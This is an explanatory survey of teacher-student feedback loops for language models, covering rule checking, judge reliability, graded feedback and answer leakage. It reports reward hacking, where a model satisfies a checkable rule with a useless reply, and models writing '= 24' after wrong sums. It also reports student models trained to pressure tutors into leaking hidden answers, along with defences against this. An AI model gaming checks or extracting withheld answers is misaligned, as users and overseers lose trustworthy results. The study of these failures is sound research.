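# Teacher-student feedback loops for language models: checking answers against rules and giving guidance instead of answers

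## What a teacher-student feedback loop is

A teacher-student feedback loop is a way to improve a language model's answers by having a second model check them. The first model, the student, attempts a task. The second, the teacher, checks the attempt against stated rules and explains what is wrong without giving the answer. The student then tries again, and this repeats until the teacher accepts an attempt or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. Since about 2022, researchers have tried versions of this on number puzzles, chess problems, sonnets and school mathematics.

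Accuracy often goes up in such a loop, but the reason is harder to establish. The student gets extra attempts as well as a critique, and in some experiments the teacher has the answer key.

### Language models, prompts and broken rules

A language model is a program that continues text. Training leaves it with a large set of numbers, its parameters, from which it computes how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, appends it, and computes again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, one factor per token:

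p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A prompt is the text from which the model starts. It usually holds the task, any rules, and perhaps a few solved examples.

The model receives rules as more text in its prompt. Adding "use each number exactly once" makes the model more likely to follow that rule, and a good model much more likely, but no separate part of the program checks the finished answer against it. Because the model writes from left to right, its first few words can also commit it to an answer that breaks a rule.

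In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 100 fairly hard puzzles from the Game of 24. Each puzzle gives four numbers, which the player must combine by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. When prompted to write out intermediate steps before the answer, known as chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles. About 60% of the sampled attempts had already failed after the first step, which could be as short as "4 + 9". These results are from spring 2023 and current models do far better, but the example shows how a model can fail to follow a rule stated plainly in its prompt.

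One simple remedy is self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought for the same problem and takes a majority vote on the final answer. With 100 samples per puzzle, it raised GPT-4's score only to 9%. Yao and colleagues point out that voting suits tasks with a limited range of possible answers, such as multiple choice. Voting also selects the most frequent answer without checking it against the rules.

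### The loop, step by step

A feedback loop adds that test. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) sets out a short algorithm in which a single model plays every part, and it adapts easily to two models. The inputs to the two-model version are a task x, a list of rules R, a student S, a teacher T and a round limit N.

1. The student writes a first attempt from the task and the rules: a₁ = S(x, R).
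2. The teacher checks the latest attempt, aₜ, against each rule in R.
3. If aₜ breaks no rule, the loop stops and returns it.
4. If aₜ fails and t = N, the loop stops without an accepted answer.
5. Otherwise the teacher writes feedback, fₜ, on what is wrong with aₜ.
6. The student writes a revised attempt from everything so far, aₜ₊₁ = S(x, R, a₁, f₁, …, aₜ, fₜ), and the loop returns to step 2.

An attempt and the feedback on it make one round. The limit N varies. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds of feedback and revision, while Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, allowed 15. Step 6 puts the whole history back into the prompt each time, so the total text the student must process grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

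The loop stops when the teacher accepts an answer or the rounds run out. Acceptance shows only that the teacher found no fault, and an unreliable teacher can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. If the teacher accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, the loop can fail only by running out of rounds.

Step 5 does not specify how much the teacher reveals. With binary feedback, the student learns only that the attempt was wrong. A critique describes the error, and guidance is feedback meant to help the student correct it without revealing the final answer.

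### One run on the Game of 24

In one puzzle, the student must make 24 from the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6. The prompt in *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) lists the puzzle's conditions as numbered rules, including that the student must use each number exactly once and may use only the four basic operations. The goal is also one of the rules.

Suppose the student offers 1+1+4+6. The teacher checks it against each rule. The expression uses each of the four given numbers once, and addition is permitted, but the sum is 12. So the teacher replies that the expression makes 12, not 24. Stechly and colleagues give this same example of feedback. In the second round, the student offers 6×4×1×1, which satisfies every rule, so the teacher accepts it and the loop stops.

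The feedback revealed very little. It included the value of the failed expression, which the student could have worked out, but not which operation to change. The student may have concluded that 12 was too small and switched to multiplication, or it may have tried something else and been lucky. We can't tell from a single run which explanation is right, and the same difficulty arises in experiments with hundreds of runs.

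Real runs are messier. Stechly and colleagues print one in which GPT-4 worked on these same four numbers with a program as the teacher. GPT-4 needed seven pieces of feedback before the program accepted an answer. Three of its attempts came to 15, 18 and 17, but it wrote "= 24" after each of them.

The third attempt in that run contained a correct expression, (6/(1/4))×1, but GPT-4 had put a sentence of explanation before it, although the prompt asked for the answer first. The program could not parse the reply and reported that the expression was malformed. In the next attempt, the student dropped the second 1, breaking a rule it had just satisfied. The arithmetic check was sound, but the code that extracted the answer was strict about format, and its feedback identified the wrong error.

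### Distillation and self-critique

The words "teacher" and "student" have an older use in machine learning, where they usually refer to distillation. Developers collect answers from a strong model (the teacher), often with the reasoning written out, and adjust the parameters of a weaker model (the student) until it produces similar answers. In *TPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this takes a lot of time and data, and that the trained student often does well only on the kind of task it was trained for.

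A feedback loop does not change the student's parameters. Everything the student gains from the teacher is in the prompt, so it is lost when the conversation ends. For example, a student that has just learned to reach 24 by multiplying may start the next puzzle by adding. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) therefore classify such methods as "inference refinement", separate from the stage at which a model's parameters change.

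Reinforcement learning, like distillation, is a training method. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely.

Self-critique is easy to confuse with the teacher-student loop, but the same model writes both the answer and the critique, and nothing outside the model checks either. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this intrinsic self-correction and argue in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that it tends to make answers to reasoning problems worse.

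A teacher-student loop differs from self-critique in where the information in the feedback comes from, and the number of models matters much less. If one copy of a model writes answers and another copy comments on them after seeing a program's verdict, the comments contain information the student did not have. If the second copy sees only the answer, the arrangement is close to self-critique, even if its designers call it something else. The term "self-improvement" does not distinguish the two, because Yang and colleagues' definition allows outside teachers, critics and verifiers as long as no human has to keep stepping in.

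### Where the idea came from

The critique-and-revise pattern appeared in December 2022 as a way to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train Anthropic's assistant to avoid harmful replies without asking people to label them. They gave a model prompts designed to draw out bad behavior, such as a request for help hacking a neighbor's wifi. After the model answered, they asked it to criticize its answer according to a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and revision. They then trained a model on the revisions, followed by reinforcement learning that used a model's judgments in place of human ratings of harm.

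The researchers also tested whether the critique was needed by asking for a revision directly. Including the critique made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. On inspection, many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, though its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. The value of critiques has therefore been in doubt since the method was introduced.

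Three papers in the spring of 2023 moved the loop from training to the time when the model answers. In one of them, Self-Refine, a single model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it, without any training. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Self-Refine as a standard case of test-time scaling, which means using more computation to produce an answer instead of using a bigger model.

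Madaan and colleagues asked for specific, actionable feedback and compared it with vaguer feedback and with none. When the task was to speed up computer programs, the model improved 27.5% of them with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% when it revised without feedback. A single attempt improved 23.9%. When the task was to rewrite text to reverse its sentiment, the scores were 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. How much the content of the feedback matters evidently depends a great deal on the task.

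In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model reads a failed attempt along with a bare signal of success or failure, writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and stores it in memory for the next attempt. The paper calls this verbal reinforcement learning because the student improves through written notes instead of changes to its parameters. On 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the reflections added 8 percentage points beyond what the student gained from seeing its previous attempt, which is some evidence that the written guidance itself helps. But the signal in this test came from comparing each answer with the known correct one. Researchers call such access an oracle, and it is usually unavailable outside a benchmark.

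The critic in *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023), a separate and fairly small model, comes closest to the teacher in the later work. The researchers took correct equations for word problems, automatically swapped a number or an operator, and trained the critic to describe the error in phrases such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". The critic learned to locate a fault without giving the correction, and it did not need the correct equation when checking the student's work. With its help, GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, improved modestly from 67.1% to 70.6% on a set of arithmetic word problems, though the critic was a much weaker model.

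In 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed Teaching via Principle Discovery (TPD), in which the student model answers test questions without the teacher's help. Before the test, the teacher, GPT-4, writes instructions for a type of problem, and the student, GPT-3.5, answers practice questions. GPT-4 then condenses the student's mistakes into general principles, which it uses to revise the instructions and choose worked examples that target the student's weak points.

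In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tried using the principles for critique and revision, and accuracy fell on all five tasks they tested. It dropped from 81.5% to 74.5% on a task about following directions and from 82.6% to 74.8% on one of arithmetic word problems. Examples chosen with the help of the same principles raised accuracy on the directions task to 97.5%. According to them, asking for feedback leads the model to treat its original answer as wrong and overhaul it. If so, accuracy fell partly because nothing stopped the loop when the first answer was correct. A sound check at step 3 of the algorithm above would have kept the student from revising those answers.

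Later systems went back to checking at answer time. *Rule-Guided Feedback* (Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the teacher present throughout, with a written list of rules for each task. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that checks the student's work before the student finishes. While a model reasons about a Game of 24 puzzle, a program tests the model's expressions and inserts the verdict into the reasoning, phrased in the first person as if the model had noticed the error itself. When an expression passes, the program reports this to the model and ends the search early.

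All of this work raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the loop keeps outputs within the rules, which depends mostly on the rules and the check. The second is whether the critique itself improves reasoning. Testing this requires comparing a student that receives feedback with one that gets the same number of blind retries, in which it isn't told what was wrong with its previous attempt.

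## Writing the rules and checking an answer against them

The teacher first checks whether an attempt breaks a rule. This takes four steps: obtaining the rules, splitting them into conditions simple enough to test one at a time, testing each condition, and combining the results into a verdict.

*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provides a checking program for each of 121 competition mathematics problems. One problem asks for a square grid of numbers (a matrix) with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank of at most 3. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the other rows can be made by scaling and adding. The program tests the size of the grid, then the diagonal, then the remaining entries, then the rank. At the first failure, it stops and returns a short reason, such as "Non-zero diagonal"; if all four tests pass,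 it accepts the grid.

A student working with this checker would learn about one broken rule per round. Even short programs like this can be wrong. Although the researchers had tested every program and reviewed one another's problems, in September 2025 they had to drop five problems and correct the checkers for another five.

### Where the rules come from

Most tasks do not come with conditions this exact. A person can write them, or a model can generate them from a description of the task. Diallo and colleagues had a model generate them from one-sentence descriptions. The chess task was described as finding the next move that gives checkmate after a given series of moves. The description for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, mentioned a dataset of 8,500 problems "solvable by basic arithmetic", which gives almost no information about what a correct answer must contain. The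 model produced nine or ten rules from each description.

Rules written by models tend to miss requirements that a task implies but doesn't state. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics, which are short lists of yes/no conditions, written by experts and by models. The experts wrote theirs without seeing the answers. Models acting as judges then applied the rubrics to 1,147 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with the experts' rubrics than with the models'. The models' rubrics covered explicit instructions well but often left out implied ones, such as the need for rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers deliberately kept hard pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks.

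*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) similarly found that replacing human-written marking rules with generated ones did not consistently preserve scoring performance on short answers in school work. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concludes that sufficiently poor rules are worse than having none.

One remedy is to test the rules against bad answers before using them. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generated list that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would pass. In the paper's system, one model writes bad answers that satisfy every current rule, a second confirms that the defect is real, and a third revises the rules so that the bad answer fails. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Averaged over nine test sets, the resulting rules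 identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rules generated in one go.

### Three kinds of rule

A rule is easiest to check if it states a single condition, contains everything needed to test it, and does not overlap with another rule. Diallo and colleagues' ten rules for chess fall short of this, since they contain only about four separate conditions on the answer. Two rules require checkmate, two require a legal move, three concern notation, and one requires a single move as the answer. Of the other two, one concerns the moves given in the puzzle, which the student did not write, and the other allows the student to ask a clarifying question.

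A program can test all four rules. Ordinary chess software can immediately check whether a move is legal in the given position and whether it gives checkmate. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called IFBench from 58 rules of this kind, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Each rule is paired with a Python function that tests it. Because a stray opening line can make a good answer fail, they also score each answer after removing its first or last line and some formatting. That would have helped the student in the Game of 24 run described earlier, whose correct expression was rejected because a sentence came before it.

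Other rules need judgment. In Diallo and colleagues' lists, the student must "use the given words naturally" in sonnets and give clear and concise answers to table questions. No program can determine whether a word fits naturally in a line, and two careful readers may disagree. But a teacher can still use the rule to find fault with a particular line and explain why.

If the list keeps only rules that code can test, a useless answer can pass. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found this in current models on IFBench. When told to include exactly five numbers in its answer to a question, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." and received full credit. That reply scored 2 out of 10 for quality, while the model's answer to the same question without the rule had scored 9.33. Across the models they tested, those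 that satisfied the most rules tended to give the worst answers. A loop that stops as soon as the code checks pass would accept such a reply in the first round, so the list also needs a rule that the answer must address the request, which takes judgment to check.

The third kind of rule restates the task. The arithmetic list includes rules to "perform calculations accurately", identify the right operations and break the problem into steps. The table list includes a rule that numerical values "must be interpreted and compared accurately". A good answer does all of this, but these rules give the teacher almost nothing to check. To find out whether the student chose the right operations, the teacher has to solve the problem itself, and the rule doesn't help, whether or not the teacher can solve it. In the Game of 24, by contrast, a teacher that doesn't know how to find a solution can still confirm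 that an expression uses each number once and makes 24.

There is a partial exception when the student writes out its working. A calculator can then catch a line such as 7 × 8 = 54, but not a correct multiplication where the problem called for division.

Rules that restate the task may still be useful to the student as reminders, but they give the teacher little basis for rejecting an answer. In Diallo and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the teacher did not have to rely on these rules because its prompt contained the correct answer, so a gain in accuracy there can't show that checking against the rules worked.

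### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker can reject a correct answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). Stechly and colleagues measured both for GPT-4 on puzzles where a program could determine whether an answer was correct. In graph coloring, the student gives each point in a network a color so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the student finds a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of objects and actions disguised.

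| Puzzle | False rejection (correct answers refused) | False acceptance (wrong answers passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph coloring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates don't describe current models, but they still show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 72.4% of the 500 colorings. Because 382 of those colorings were wrong, a checker that rejected every one would have scored 76.4%.

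A false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong answer, while a false rejection makes the student revise a correct one, often in response to a description of an error that does not exist. The student may not find the correct answer again, and even if it does, the checker may reject it a second time.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker has a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate a. In any round, the chance of accepting a correct answer is p(1 − r) and the chance of accepting a wrong one is (1 − p)a. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

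p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

This is higher than p only if 1 − r is greater than a, so the checker helps only if it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. GPT-4 failed this test in graph coloring, where it accepted 4.2% of correct colorings and 6.5% of wrong ones. If the student is right 16% of the time, as GPT-4 was on a single attempt, only about 11% of the accepted colorings would be correct.

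The formula is optimistic because it is based on every attempt being equally likely to succeed and leaves out the effect of bad feedback. On the Game of 24, GPT-4's rates easily met the condition, but GPT-4 solved no more puzzles when it checked its own answers in a loop than it did in a single attempt.

In an earlier experiment, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) ran such a loop on 100 coloring problems. GPT-4 produced a correct coloring in 40 of the runs, but as the checker it did not recognize any of them. In 39 of these runs it wrongly claimed that some same-colored points were connected, and the loop discarded the correct coloring and moved on to a wrong answer. The remaining correct coloring was kept only because it came after the last check.

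### How reliable current judges are

Recent studies usually report balanced accuracy, so that a checker can't score well by rejecting everything. It averages the share of satisfied rules that the checker marks as satisfied and the share of broken rules that it marks as broken. Guessing scores 50%, and GPT-4 scored about 49% on graph coloring.

Current models do much better. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models 2,458 checks, each pairing one rule with one piece of work, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of long research reports, scoring 94.7%. GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding session records, which run to about 49,000 tokens, scoring 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records, so the best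 judges were about as reliable as a trained person.

These scores apply to well-written rules. Peng and colleagues removed any that called for subjective preference, combined several conditions or depended on missing information, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date given. They would probably have removed a rule about using words naturally.

Small error rates also add up over a list of rules. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied rules, and its errors are independent, an answer that satisfies all ten rules on a list passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The loop would send back the other 40% of these correct answers, and a longer list would increase that share.

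Peng and colleagues found that judges made two common mistakes. Some judgments were too lenient, accepting partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole rule. Others were too strict, adding a requirement that the rule did not contain, such as particular wording. Which mistake a judge tended to make depended on the model and the kind of work. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions and more permissive on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly the reverse. The three strongest judges made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on reports and 21% on coding. This suggests that a second judge from another company would catch errors that repeating the first would not. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes.

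Judge models score lower on harder cases. For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,452 checks on which four judge models had disagreed even when they looked at each rule separately. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 56.0% on these checks, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%. But o3 had an advantage, because the reference labels for this set were the verdicts that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on. People who rechecked a sample of labels from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of them, so a judge's lower score may partly reflect errors in the labels.

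Pan and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged one rule per call and wrote out its reasoning first. When given the whole list at once, it scored 70.4% with reasoning and 63.4% without. In Peng and colleagues' tests on coding sessions, every model also lost accuracy once a call contained four or five rules, but the changes on research reports were small. Checking rules one at a time takes more compute because the judge has to reread the work for each rule.

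Rules about format and about staying in a role were among the hardest for judges, but a program can often test format exactly.

### Code for the checks, a model for the feedback

The natural design therefore uses code to check the rules it can and a model to check the rest. A simple version decides in advance which rules each will check. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses code for formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and a model for rules about meaning and for business and legal requirements. The model's agreement with human annotators was 0.82.

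Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automate the whole process for instructions they have not seen before. Their system works as follows:

1. A model reads the instruction, lists its rules, and writes a logical formula that records how they combine. Most rules simply have to hold together, but some apply only under a condition or offer a choice.
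2. The model sorts the rules into those that code can test and those that depend on meaning.
3. For each rule of the first kind it writes a short Python program. For each of the second kind it writes a short prompt that asks a model about that rule alone.
4. The system runs all the checks, and a logic solver combines the results into a verdict.
5. If the answer fails, the system reports which rule it broke, together with the code or the reasoning behind the finding.

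The researchers tested this on 820 pieces of writing, of which 429 broke at least one rule. When GPT-4.1 judged each text as a whole, it passed 347 of the 429. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting, and it usually passed texts with the right topic and tone. Most of the improvement came from separating the rules and using a solver to combine the verdicts, which reduced the number to 81 without code for the individual checks. Adding that code reduced it to 23.

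The full system was slightly worse at accepting correct texts. It rejected 18 of the 391, compared with 2 for GPT-4.1 alone, which had hardly rejected anything.

All 23 remaining false acceptances occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the student's text when passing it to the checking program, and the altered version satisfied the rules. Using ordinary software to pass the student's exact words to the program should prevent this error.

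The design also needs a capable model. The small model GPT-4o-mini put rules in the wrong group for 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it tried to test whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". With this model, the mixed system did worse than simply asking for a verdict.

When the rules are known beforehand, a developer can write the checking code once and avoid the sorting problem. Diallo and colleagues did this for sonnets, using a program that tests rhyme and syllable counts and passes the result to the teacher along with the poem. The teacher has to turn that result into guidance the student can use, which is much easier if the program reports more than pass or fail. For instance, Stechly and colleagues' coloring checker identifies the two connected points that share a color.

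Su and colleagues tested how much that extra detail helps by giving GPT-4.1 the system's findings on nine instructions it had failed to follow. When the feedback identified the broken rule, GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable text for all nine in fewer than five rounds. When the feedback indicated only that the text had failed, GPT-4.1 never succeeded on three of them in 15 rounds, and a fourth took 11. Nine cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but extra attempts can't explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 had more attempts with the less detailed feedback.

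## Feedback that guides without giving the answer

Once an attempt has failed the check, the teacher has to decide how much to tell the student. Suppose a jacket costs $80, and a shop takes 25% off and then another 10% off the reduced price. The student is asked for the final price. In step 1 it adds the discounts to get 35%, in step 2 it works out that 35% of $80 is $28, and in step 3 it answers $52. The correct answer is $54, because the second discount applies to $60. The teacher could respond at any of these levels:

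| Level | Feedback on the answer of $52 | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "That is wrong." | Solve the problem again, with one answer ruled out |
| Rule broken | "The second discount must come off the reduced price." | Find where the working breaks the rule, and repair it |
| Place of the error | "Your first mistake is in step 1." | Work out what is wrong with adding the discounts |
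| Explanation | "The 10% applies to a smaller amount than the 25%, so you can't add them." | Find a method that works |
| Hint at the method | "Take off the first discount, write down the new price, and start from there." | Do two short calculations |
| Worked steps, result masked | "25% of $80 is $20, which leaves $60. 10% of $60 is $6, which leaves [hidden]." | Subtract 6 from 60 |
| Answer | "It costs $54." | Copy it |

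The order is only approximate. In this problem, the rule is almost a method, and a full explanation can leave the student less to do than a vague hint would.

Telling the teacher not to state the answer excludes only the last row. Leakage also includes feedback that makes the answer trivial to work out. The masked steps therefore leak, even though a search of the feedback for "54" would find nothing.

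### How much a bare "wrong" gives away

Even the verdict carries information, and how much depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes/no question, "wrong" gives the answer away. On a question with n options, a student that never repeats a rejected answer needs at most n − 1 rejections before only the correct option is left. If it picks at random among the options that remain, its chance of having found the answer by attempt k is k/n:

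| Possible answers | Attempt 1 | By attempt 2 | By attempt 4 | By attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |

Suppose a student answers a multiple-choice question with n options, is right with probability p on its first attempt, and guesses at random among the remaining options after each rejection. It is right by the second attempt with probability p + (1 − p)/(n − 1). With four options and p = 60%, accuracy rises from 60% to 73%, 87% and 100% over four attempts, even though the teacher has said only "wrong". Asking the student to try again gives it the same information if the loop continues only after wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor test of advice unless a comparison student gets the same number of retries without advice.

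On an open problem, a rejection rules out only one of a very large number of candidates, but it can still help a great deal because the candidates are not equally likely. Suppose that over many runs the student answers $52 to the jacket problem 70% of the time, $54 25% of the time and something else 5% of the time. If it is told that $52 is wrong and avoids that answer, its chance of answering $54 rises to 0.25/0.30, or 83%, even if its handling of discounts has not improved. A bare verdict works well when a problem has one common mistake and the student's second most likely answer is usually right.

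Feedback slightly more detailed than "right" or "wrong" can reveal far more over several rounds, even if no reply contains the answer. For example, the answer might be a whole number from 0 to 999. If the teacher replies "too high" or "too low" to each wrong guess, the student can halve the range each time and is certain to reach the answer within ten attempts. If the teacher says only "right" or "wrong", ten different random guesses will include the answer 1% of the time.

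*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for the error's location. Suppose a solution has L steps, with S possible choices at each step, and only one sequence of choices is correct.

- If the teacher gives only a verdict, each failure rules out one complete sequence, so the student may have to try nearly all Sᴸ of them.
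- If the teacher identifies the first wrong step, it also confirms every step before it. The student can search one step at a time, which takes at most about S × L attempts.
- If the teacher also supplies the correct version of that step, the student needs only about L attempts.

With four choices at each of five steps, these come to 1,024, 20 and 5 attempts. The numbers are only illustrative, because real problems usually have more than one correct route and a student doesn't try every possibility in turn. The calculation also assumes that the teacher identifies the first error correctly.

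### Teachers that already have the answer

Privileged information, meaning anything the teacher sees and the student does not, can help the teacher find errors. It may be the final answer, a worked solution or the results of running the student's program on hidden tests. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* that a teacher with this information doesn't have to be a better model than the student. For example, a teacher that sees the correct answer, $54, can more easily explain why the student's answer of $52 is wrong.

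How much it helps to give the teacher the answer depends on the task. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), students solved 19.5% of puzzles about unfamiliar languages within ten attempts when the teacher didn't have the answer, and 46.3% when it did. Giving the teacher answers or reference solutions made much less difference on competition mathematics and programming.

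A weak teacher may be unable to turn the correct answer into a useful hint. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models their own failed reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that would have helped. When the same models tried again with these hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Many of the hints were too general, contradicted themselves or had no real content.

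Giving the teacher the answer also risks a leak. The teacher's prompt contains both the answer and an instruction to keep it secret, but like any rule in a prompt, that instruction makes a leak less likely without preventing it. Other instructions may also encourage a leak. Cupiał and colleagues tell the teacher to give "the most informative piece of information" for the next attempt without the final answer, but if a teacher has the answer, that is the most informative thing it could give.

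### Preventing leaks

The surest way to keep the teacher from revealing the answer is to withhold it from the teacher. Cupiał and colleagues did this in their main experiments because small models tend to reveal the answer. A capable teacher may still solve the problem itself and reveal the result.

The usual precaution is to tell the teacher in its prompt not to state the final answer. Cupiał and colleagues also let the teacher reason privately before writing its feedback between two markers, and their software passes only the text between them to the student. But if the software can't find the markers, it passes on the whole reply, which may include the private reasoning. Blocking the reply and asking for another would be safer.

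A filter can check the feedback before the student sees it. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan rejected any hint that contained the answer and had the model write another, up to three times. If the last hint still contained the answer, they replaced it with a mask.

Masking by pattern matching removes particular characters, so the information may survive in another form. A filter that looks for "54" would miss "fifty-four" and "60 − 6". Masking can also remove harmless text. If the answer to the jacket problem had been 10, the filter would have hidden the size of the second discount. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan acknowledge that subtle leaks may have remained and that their filter may have rejected some harmless hints.

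### How often teachers leak

Klissarov and colleagues used two checks to see whether their teachers revealed the solution. A program searched each piece of feedback for an exact copy of the solution, and a judge model, which can also recognize a paraphrase, read the question, the solution and the feedback and decided whether the teacher had revealed it. On average, the two checks flagged 0.3% of cases.

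Cupiał and colleagues used only a judge model, but they defined a leak more broadly, as any confidential information that made the problem trivial for the student. At most 5% of each teacher model's feedback contained a leak, and teachers without access to the answer leaked least. They audited two of the study's four sets of tasks, with one student model.

Both rates are low, but the 5% applies to individual pieces of feedback, and a student who makes ten attempts at a problem can receive nine. If a teacher leaked the answer in 5% of its feedback and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak in nine pieces would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. At a leak rate of 1%, it would be about 9%. The share of problems with at least one leak would be a more informative measure, since a single leak is enough to solve a problem.

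The result also depends on what the judge counts as a leak. Cupiał and colleagues include an exchange about a visual puzzle from a set of tasks their audit did not cover. The student had to infer from examples how to turn one colored shape into a cross made of four copies. It recognized the cross but flipped some of the copies instead of rotating them. The teacher then gave the correct orientation of all four: the left copy unchanged, the top one turned 90° clockwise, the right one 180° and the bottom one 270°. The student followed these instructions and solved the puzzle. The teacher never showed the finished grid, but it supplied the whole rule, and this kind of puzzle is meant to test whether the student can infer the rule.

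### Students that try to get the answer

A human learner might press the teacher for the answer, which the student in an ordinary loop doesn't do. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested how well teacher models resist this pressure in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*. They gave the teachers the solutions to 240 grade-school word problems, with instructions not to reveal them, and trained a student model to extract the answers through persuasion and pressure over many turns.

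Teachers based on three open models of up to 32 billion parameters leaked the answer in 34%, 70% and 82% of conversations. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, still leaked it in 80%. GPT-5 did much better, leaking the answer in 4.58% of its responses, although rates per response and per conversation are not directly comparable.

Two defenses made leaks much less common. In one, the teacher had to write out how it planned to guide the student before replying. In the other, a second model checked each reply for leaks and a third rewrote any that failed. For the 32-billion-parameter teacher, the share of conversations with a leak fell from 70% to 3% with planning and to 4% with checking. The weakest teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved less, from 82% to 38% with planning and to 61% with checking.

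Zhao and colleagues counted only explicit disclosure as a leak. In one conversation, GPT-5 told the student that the answer was in a narrow range of whole numbers, such as between 9 and 11, and they did not count this. At most three numbers fit that range, so the student would know the answer after at most two wrong guesses.

On programming tasks, several teachers gradually gave away the solution through their hints. They began with general guidance, then gave an outline of the program and fragments of code, and finally joined the fragments into a complete solution. Checking each message separately might have passed every hint except the last. The same could happen with a cooperative student if a teacher adds a little more detail after each failure.

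### What knowing the place of an error is worth

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, to five kinds of task, including alphabetical sorting and arithmetic. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. The marking for the fifth was mostly automatic.

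The models were much worse at this. GPT-4 did best, but it correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions. This result is three years old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

The second half of the experiment has held up better over time. The researchers used the true location of the mistake, kept the steps before it and had PaLM 2 rewrite the mistaken step, with up to eight tries to produce a different one. The model then continued from the new step to a final answer. It received no explanation of what was wrong. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

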